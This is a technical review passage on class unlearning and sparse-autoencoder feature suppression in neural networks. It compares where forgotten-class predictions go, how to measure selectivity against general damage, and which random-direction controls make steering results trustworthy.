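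The size of the tilt strongly affects the score on this test. In a separate series of runs on automobiles, training towards the proportional split gave a score of 47.2%, and $\kappa = 10$ gave 82.1%, a large gain for a tilt that barely changes the desired probabilities. The test may exaggerate this gain, since each image either passes or fails and a small rise in the truck logit can make many images pass. The aim is to match the retrained model's score of 90.1%, and the 87.8% at $\kappa = 15$ is closer than the 98.6% at $\kappa = 20$. Accuracy on the remaining classes had also dropped sharply at $\kappa = 20$.

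Calculating similarity separately for each image scored only 65.6%, even though images within a class can differ in what they resemble, as a van is more like a truck than a sports car is. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues explain that retrained models move the whole missing class towards the same few neighbours, with little variation between images, so the per-image detail mostly adds noise.

The test covers only one class, so a network could pass by classifying every automobile as a truck. It also uses raw logits, so adding the same amount to every logit can change the score, as well as Flovik's critical threshold, without changing any label or probability. Using probabilities instead would fix this. A low score also does not prove that few automobiles are labelled "truck", because truck can have the highest logit for an automobile and still score lower than it would for a real truck.

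A second test ranks the methods differently. An attacker sees a network's outputs and guesses whether it came from retraining or from an unlearning method, so the ideal accuracy is 50%. The attacker could distinguish all three methods from retraining, guessing correctly 71.1% of the time for TREW, 97.5% for SalUn, and 71.9% for SCRUB, another earlier method. SCRUB nearly matched TREW here, although it scored only 9.7% on the nearest-class test for automobiles.

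Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report label shares for one class, the willow trees of CIFAR-100. After unlearning, the model labelled 25% of willow images as palm trees, 17% as forests and 14% as oaks. The remaining 44% received other labels, so predictions for a class with several similar classes can spread out much more than those for automobiles. They do not report the shares for a retrained model, which would show whether this spread is the right one.

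Lost predictions are harder to track when several classes are removed, because a class that receives them may be removed next. If truck is removed as well as automobile, the photograph's proportional split becomes 67% ship and 33% frog. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues removed classes from CIFAR-100 one after another, the average nearest-class score fell from 96.3% for one class to 87.1% for ten. They suspect that small errors build up as later edits disturb earlier ones. They chose the classes at random and give no scores from retrained models for them, so part of the drop may be due to which classes they chose.

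### Earlier and simpler ways to redistribute

*Machine Unlearning* (Baumhauer, Schöttle and Zeppelzauer, 2020) addressed the question of where lost predictions should go before TREW did. Its goal was to remove a class so that nobody could tell from the outputs that the network had ever been trained on it.

Linear filtration starts with the network's average logits for each class. It then finds a linear map that drops the target logit, leaves the other classes' averages otherwise unchanged, and sends the target class's average to a chosen list of logits. The engineer can multiply this map into the final layer and discard the original weights. The simplest choice for the list is the target class's average without the target logit. The map then only deletes the target output, which gives the proportional split.

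Baumhauer and colleagues preferred a version called normalization. They expected automobiles, for example, to have unnaturally low scores for all other classes, so they added a constant to those scores to make their mean match that of the remaining classes. By the formula, normalization adds the same number to all of an image's remaining logits, though the number depends on the image. The labels and probabilities are therefore the same as after deleting the output. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, normalization changed 0.0% of labels compared with simple deletion.

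The raw logits were harder to recognize after normalization than after simple deletion. Baumhauer and colleagues trained 100 small networks with airplanes and 100 without, removed the airplane class from the first group, and asked a classifier to guess each network's group from its logits for one airplane image. The classifier was right about 80% of the time after simple deletion and 57% after normalization, compared with 50% for random guessing.

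That second figure is also evidence about the proportional split. The probabilities can be calculated from the normalized logits, so they cannot contain more information than the logits do. If the classifier was close to the best possible, the proportional split for airplanes must have been hard to distinguish from a retrained network's output. The average probabilities plotted for airplanes also closely match those of the retrained networks.

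Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found a clear mismatch on the same dataset. The two studies looked at different classes, but the difference in networks may matter more. Baumhauer and colleagues used small networks that labelled about 69% of images correctly, while the ResNet-18 reached about 95%. If training gradually hides the resemblance between automobiles and trucks, the proportional split should be a fair guide in a weak network but a poor one in a strong network. Comparing the split with retrained networks at several stages of training would test this. The match was also weaker for handwritten zeros, where the best of three classifiers was still right 72% of the time after normalization.

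*Deep Unlearning* works inside the network instead. It uses singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Let $P_f$ be the matrix that projects activations onto the scaled directions of the target class and $P_r$ the matrix for the remaining classes. The method removes

$$P_f\,(I - P_r)$$

from the inputs of every linear and convolutional layer, by a single change to the weights. The factor $I - P_r$ protects directions that the remaining classes also use. If automobiles and trucks share a direction for wheels, the wheels largely survive and continue to count as evidence for a truck. In terms of the steering example, this keeps truck's loss per unit small, and truck can then inherit the label.

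The paper illustrates the intended result with a toy example. Each input is two numbers, so a flat map can show which of four classes the network assigns to every possible input. After the edit, the removed class's area goes to the classes that border it, and the paper includes a map of a retrained model for comparison. With real images, this transfer is only partial, judging by the score of 52.2% for automobiles, compared with 90.1% after retraining.

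*MPRU* (Peng, Gunamardi and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent filter that leaves the network unchanged and needs only its output probabilities. The filter first removes from those probabilities the component along the target class's average output. It uses what remains to rescale the other classes, then redistributes the target's probability in proportions that are the same for every image. Read literally, the formula for these proportions gives zero, because it projects the average output onto the space perpendicular to that same average. Using the average before projection would fix this.

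Fixed proportions can change the outcome for unusual images. A photo of a car on a ferry might score 0.50 for automobile, 0.45 for ship, 0.04 for truck and 0.01 for frog. Splitting automobile's 0.50 in proportion to the other scores gives ship 90%, truck 8% and frog 2%. If the filter instead divides the 0.50 in fixed proportions that reflect typical automobiles, such as 0.70 truck, 0.20 ship and 0.10 frog, the result is ship 55%, truck 39% and frog 6%, ignoring the filter's rescaling step.

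Peng and colleagues argue that labels are useless for judging the result on target images, since every remaining label is wrong. They instead compare full lists of probabilities with those of a retrained model, and report that the two are consistently similar. Comparing probabilities is more informative, but wrong labels can also show differences that accuracy misses. For example, a retrained model that calls automobiles trucks and a filtered model that calls them frogs both have zero accuracy on automobiles.

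### Why zero accuracy does not mean the class is gone

Many interventions in this field act only on the last step of the network. After Flovik's weight edit, a church image produces the same 512 activations as before. Anyone with some labelled pictures of churches can train a new final layer on those activations and get the class back. Output reweighting also leaves the activations unchanged. Last-layer steering subtracts the same vector from every image's activations, which the biases of a new final layer can cancel.

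Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, measured how much of a class such a new layer recovers. They trained it on the network's features (the activations passed to its final layer), with labels for all classes, including the removed ones. In one case, they kept everything fixed except the final layer of a network that recognizes the faces of 100 people. The new layer recognized a removed person in 98.9% of test images. It did equally well whether or not the old final layer had learned that person, because the features were the same.

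More surprisingly, on CIFAR-100 the new layer recognized 75.5% of images from classes that a fully retrained ResNet-18 had never been trained on. Recovery with an untrained ResNet-18 was only 4.6%, so random features are not enough. Over 21 combinations of dataset, network and number of removed classes, average recovery was 78.4% after retraining and 80.1% before. This small gap understates the effect of full retraining, because four of the seven pairs of dataset and network had only their final layer retrained, as with the face recognizer. Retraining only that layer leaves recovery unchanged.

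Recovery was higher in more accurate networks. A network that has learned to separate trucks, ships and buses well probably has features for wheels, windows and outlines, which also separate automobiles from everything else. Automobiles and trucks merge into shared clusters in the maps of retrained networks, but this does not rule out such a separation, because a two-dimensional map can hide differences that are available to a classifier using all the dimensions.

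A class can therefore be "gone" in two senses. The network may behave as if it had never trained on the automobile photographs, or its features may no longer allow any new classifier to pick out automobiles. Retraining the network without those photographs achieves only the first.

Cai and colleagues designed a method called ERASE for the second goal, for a service that gives its customers features instead of labels. It leaves the network unchanged and edits the features on their way out:

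1. If the network would label an image "automobile", ERASE picks one of the remaining classes at random.
2. It moves the image's features so that the automobiles sent to that class have roughly the average and the spread of its real members.
3. It pushes the features a little further, if necessary, until the original final layer gives the chosen label.

After this edit, the new final layer recognized an average of 0.05% of images from the removed classes across the same 21 combinations. A variant that stores the average and spread of every class beforehand also makes it hard to detect that the service has moved an image.

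ERASE relabels removed images at random, which no retrained network would do. With nine classes left, each receives about 11% of the automobiles, so frog gets as many as truck. The labels are random because sending most automobiles to truck and most cats to dog would leave a clue to the original class. When Cai and colleagues chose labels by the network's own scores instead, the new layer recognized about 17% of the removed images. Sending automobiles to truck therefore suits an engineer who wants a network to behave as if it had never seen them, but not one who wants to hide them from new classifiers.

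In some tasks, one class is a more natural destination for the lost predictions. In segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, Cai and colleagues add a removed class's probability to background. If dog is removed, a pixel with probabilities of 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for sofa and 0.1 for background becomes background, with a total of 0.8. The proportional split would have made it sofa.

Even ERASE removes the class only from what customers receive. The network behind the service keeps all its weights and must still recognize each automobile to select which features to move.

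## Selectivity: telling suppression of one class from general damage

An edit that brings accuracy on one class to zero may have damaged the rest of the network too. Selectivity compares the two losses. At a given strength, it is the accuracy that the target class has lost minus the average accuracy that the other classes have lost:

$$S(\alpha) = \bigl[A_t(0) - A_t(\alpha)\bigr] - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq t}\bigl[A_i(0) - A_i(\alpha)\bigr]$$

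Here $A_i(\alpha)$ is the accuracy on class $i$ at suppression strength $\alpha$, $t$ is the target class and $K$ is the number of classes. If every class starts at the same accuracy, selectivity is the vertical gap between the target's suppression curve and the average of the other classes' curves.

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, applies the same idea to language models. For each class of text, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. They then ablate the autoencoder features most relevant to one class and check whether only that class's probe gets worse.

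### A gap that opens and closes

The next table shows an invented sweep for a network with 100 classes, all starting at 80% accuracy.

| Strength | Target class | Average of the others | Worst-hit other class | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| 1 | 76% | 80% | 79% | 4 |
| 2 | 20% | 78% | 60% | 58 |
| 3 | 2% | 70% | 25% | 68 |
| 5 | 0% | 30% | 0% | 30 |
| Extreme | 0% | 1% | 0% | 1 |

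The same edit is selective at a strength of 2 but causes general damage at 5. The gap between accuracy on the target class and accuracy on the other classes eventually closes, because extreme steering or weight scaling usually makes the network give every image the same label. Here, that label is one of the 99 non-target classes.

The strength with the highest selectivity is not necessarily the best one to use. With 100 test images per class, going from strength 2 to 3 raises selectivity by 10 points, but the target class loses 18 more correct labels and the other classes together lose 792 more. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) criticizes the probe version of the measure on these grounds. Because the score is a difference between two losses, it favours whichever method edits more.

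Like overall accuracy, selectivity can hide the complete loss of one non-target class. A limit on the worst loss avoids both problems. *How Far Can You Steer?* sets such a limit for seven behaviours of language models, including flattery and refusal. The procedure rules out any strength at which the score on any of three general tests falls by more than a fixed number of points. It then picks the remaining strength with the largest effect on the behaviour and checks that setting on new questions. With a limit of 1 point, only 9 of 24 settings kept their effect and stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did. Some failures at 1 point may come from the strict statistics, which fail a setting unless the data rule out a loss above the limit.

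Such a limit protects only the abilities being measured. At the 3-point limit, accuracy fell by an average of 10 points on school-level maths problems, which were not used to choose the strengths. The test had only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Image classifiers are easier to check because their list of classes is complete.

### Aquarium fish among 100 classes

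In Imagenette, suppressing "church" left accuracy on the other nine classes almost unchanged. Flovik also tried a harder case, a ResNet-18 trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, which started at about 80% accuracy. Many of the autoencoder's features were active for several classes at once, but one was active mainly for aquarium fish.

Flovik suppressed this feature by weight scaling and by steering, and the two sets of curves looked similar. Accuracy on aquarium fish fell as suppression grew stronger. Accuracy on the other classes changed little at moderate strengths and more at high ones. Overall, these off-target effects were larger than on Imagenette.

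Flovik blames the autoencoder, whose settings came from the Imagenette experiments without further tuning, and argues that the editing method can't be the main problem because both methods gave nearly the same result. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a weakness in the network itself, which would affect both methods because they act on the last layer through the same decoder column. A network that gets a fifth of its images wrong probably has small margins on many others, which makes their labels easier to change.

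Measuring how much margin the other classes lose would help distinguish these explanations. Suppressing a poor feature should remove a large share of their margin, whereas in a fragile network even a small loss would flip many labels.

### The tower feature

In the Imagenette network, Flovik found a "tower" feature that was often active on churches and also on tower-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, left accuracy on churches largely unchanged and slightly raised accuracy on chain saws. Strengthening it raised accuracy on petrol pumps and slightly lowered it on chain saws.

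The arithmetic of the last layer shows why a feature can be active for a class that does not rely on it. If the feature has value $f$ on an image and decoder column $c$, removing its contribution reduces the target's lead over rival $k$ by

$$f\,(w_t - w_k)\cdot c$$

Activity is only the first factor, $f$. If the final layer weights the feature's direction equally for both classes, removing the feature doesn't change the margin between them, however active it was. Even when the margin does shrink, the label changes only if the feature contributed more than the whole margin. Suppose the tower feature contributes 2 to the margin of both a church and a petrol pump. If it is removed, a church with a margin of 6 keeps its label, but a petrol pump with a margin of 1.5 loses it.

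Flovik's explanation is that the classifier can also recognize churches by other features, such as stained glass and steeples, but depends on the tower shape to recognize some older, column-shaped petrol pumps. This fits the results, but the tower feature might instead contribute less to the church logit. Measuring how much the margin falls on church images would show which is true.

Flovik interprets the chain saw result as a sign that the tower feature inhibits the "chain saw" class through a spurious correlation, but there are at least two other possible explanations. The model may have misclassified some chain saws as petrol pumps, then classified them correctly when the petrol pump logit fell, which the confusion matrix would show. The change may also have little to do with towers, because weight scaling shrinks every activation in the decoder column, even on images where the feature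 is inactive. The effect is also slight, perhaps only a few images, so it needs to be compared with the effect of an unrelated edit of similar size.

In language models too, how active a feature is can be a misleading guide to its effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) distinguishes input features, which are strongly active on certain text, from output features, which influence what the model writes. One input feature was highly active on the word "primary", but steering with it did not meaningfully change the topic. At high strength, the model just repeated the word "school".

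### What random features can do

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) shows most clearly why a random control is needed. An attribution graph maps which of a model's internal features influenced one another and the final answer on a single prompt. Birardi and Paulo grouped these features by concept, such as "Texas" or "Austin", and tested the groups by trying to swap one answer for another. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they suppressed the features for Texas and its cities and amplified those for another state. The swap succeeds if the model names the other state's capital.

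The control repeated each swap with the same number of random features in each layer, drawn from outside the concept groups. The table gives results at the default strengths.

| Subject | Original answer gone: labelled features | Original answer gone: random features | Intended answer given: labelled features | Intended answer given: random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
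| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

For state capitals, the labelled features removed the original answer in 92.8% of cases, but random features removed it almost as often. In the other three subjects, random features removed it more often. The 92.8% alone is therefore weak evidence that the labelled features carry the original answer. Using labelled rather than random features makes a clear difference only to whether the model gives the intended answer. Birardi and Paulo explain that any sufficiently broad disturbance can remove an answer, but producing a particular new one requires features that encode it.

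The default strengths probably make suppression look easier than it is. Each swap also amplified features at a strength of 20, which alone may have suppressed many answers. Most successful swaps in a finer search used strengths near 2.4 or 6.9, and at 20 the model sometimes produced garbled text. At lower strengths, labelled features might suppress the answer while random ones do not. Random edits are not always this harmful, since removing random units from AlexNet barely affected its accuracy.

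Without a control, a fall in target accuracy shows only that the edit was strong enough to change the network's answers on those inputs. The accuracy curves for the other classes can rule out uniform damage, but they don't show that the chosen feature matters. Under last-layer steering, almost any direction lowers some logits faster than others, so some class usually loses accuracy first. If ten classes were equally robust, about one random direction in ten would lower accuracy on churches first. A fair comparison therefore needs many random directions, all scored on the same target class.

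An easier check is to reverse the sign of the edit. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) studied a feature that was most active when a small Qwen model wrote disclaimers about being an AI. On questions about its identity, 87.5% of the unsteered answers contained a disclaimer. Subtracting the feature's direction at a strength of 1,000 reduced this to 3.1%, and adding it at the same strength reduced it to 0%. Since both edits removed nearly all the disclaimers, their removal alone is weak evidence of what the feature does.

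General damage can also easily go unnoticed at intermediate strengths. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added the direction at a strength of 500, a standard check for very short or looping text flagged none of the 96 answers, but a stricter check for repeated phrases and limited vocabulary flagged 84.

### Matching the control

Researchers usually give the random direction the same length as the feature's direction, which makes it a weak control. In $n$ dimensions, a random direction of length one changes a logit by roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ as much as a perfectly aligned one. For the 512 activations of ResNet-18, that is about 1/23. A random direction may therefore leave accuracy unchanged only because it barely changes any logit, whereas the direction of a feature from an unrelated class might lower accuracy substantially.

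*SteerCheck* (2026) therefore recommends matching the effect on the model instead. *How Far Can You Steer?* does this by adjusting each random direction until it changes the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real direction does, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. On average, the real directions shifted the probability of the behaviour 12.4 percentage points the intended way, while the adjusted random directions shifted it by close to zero.

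An average effect near zero over random directions doesn't show that the individual effects are small, because a random direction is as likely to raise a behaviour as to lower it, so strong effects can cancel out. The spread matters more, and *How Far Can You Steer?* also compares each real direction with the top 2.5% of its random ones. But accuracy on a class usually starts high, so strong pushes in opposite directions can both lower it, and the average over random directions is then informative.

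Another control rebuilds the steering direction after randomly swapping the positive and negative examples within each pair. *SteerCheck* warns that the result can still resemble the original direction. Swapping largely cancels what the pairs share, but the differences between pairs also average out. Rescaling the small remainder to full length can therefore restore much of the original direction, sometimes with its sign reversed.

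Controls that use random directions can also underestimate the damage from suppressing real features. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three related features together, 7 of 72 answers, including recipes and instructions for changing a tyre, had placeholder codes in place of content. With random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount, 6 of 2,400 answers did. When they suppressed five other sets of three features, no answers had placeholders, but between 8% and 54% broke down in other ways.

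For an image classifier, the equivalent control is to suppress another class's feature. Suppose the classifier stops recognizing churches when the "church" feature is suppressed, but still recognizes them when the "golf ball" feature is suppressed with a similar overall effect on the network. The difference must then come from the choice of feature. Flovik's sweeps over all ten Imagenette classes could provide this comparison if each included accuracy on the non-target classes. Flovik reports no random-direction control.

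Passing these controls shows that the direction matters, but not that the autoencoder has found a feature the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with some parts fixed at random values or held close to them. On a test of targeted edits, these scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones. This may be because an autoencoder offers tens of thousands of directions, and some will suit a given edit by chance. A stricter control would use the same procedure to choose a feature from a partly random autoencoder.

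*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes another way an intervention can mislead. It can use one direction to tell inputs apart and an unrelated direction to change the output, which makes it look as if the network connects the two. In gated steering, for example, if a detector recognizes churches and the edit acts only on the images it selects, even a crude edit can have perfect selectivity because it never touches the other classes.

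### Crowded features

Selectivity is harder when feature directions overlap. Suppose the target class and a similar class each depend on their own unit direction, and the cosine between the two directions is 0.2. Suppression along the target's direction that lowers the target logit by 1 then lowers the similar class's logit by 0.2. If both classes start with the same margin over a third class whose logit doesn't change, flipping the similar class's prediction takes five times the suppression strength needed to flip the target's. With a cosine of 0.5, it takes only twice the strength, so the range of strengths that flips only the target is much narrower.

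*Steering Clear* (Krasheninnikov and Krueger, 2024), an early study, tested crowding in a toy classifier that assigns several labels to each input. Simple steering vectors performed worse as the number of features increased relative to the number of dimensions. More flexible methods, including some based on projection, handled the crowding if they had enough training data, but the simple vectors usually did better with little data. The toy model did not include superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions and so they must overlap, which may be the most important source of interference in real networks.

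Crowding may also make a feature look more powerful than it is. *Look Before You Steer* measured the smallest push along a feature's direction that raised a language model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Crowded features, those with many close neighbours, generally needed smaller pushes. The rank correlation between crowding and required strength was −0.29 in a 2-billion-parameter model and −0.55 in a 9-billion-parameter model, at the same layer number. The proposed explanation is that a push along one direction also activates neighbouring features that promote the same behaviour.

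If suppression works the same way as amplification, a low half-accuracy point could mean that the edit weakened several related features at once, rather than that the class relies heavily on one. This overlap would probably also harm similar classes, but *Look Before You Steer* tested only amplification and did not measure off-target effects. Plotting selectivity against crowding for every feature in a classifier would test both predictions.

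### Reporting a sweep

A sound report of a suppression sweep gives readers enough information to distinguish a selective edit from a merely strong one:

- It shows the accuracy curve of every class, with the starting accuracy and the number of test images. If there are too many classes for one plot, the target, the average and the worst-hit classes can go in the plot and the rest in a table.
- It repeats the sweep with many random directions, adjusted to disturb unrelated inputs as much as the feature does, and with at least one feature from another class.
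- It records confidence and margins as well as accuracy, as Sharma did for every blurred image. It does so for target and non-target images alike, because shrinking margins can reveal off-target damage before any label changes.
- It covers strengths from zero to well past the point where other classes begin to fail, with closely spaced steps where accuracy falls fastest. It also defines the unit of strength, including the length of the direction.
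- If it recommends a particular strength, it tests that strength on images that played no part in the choice.
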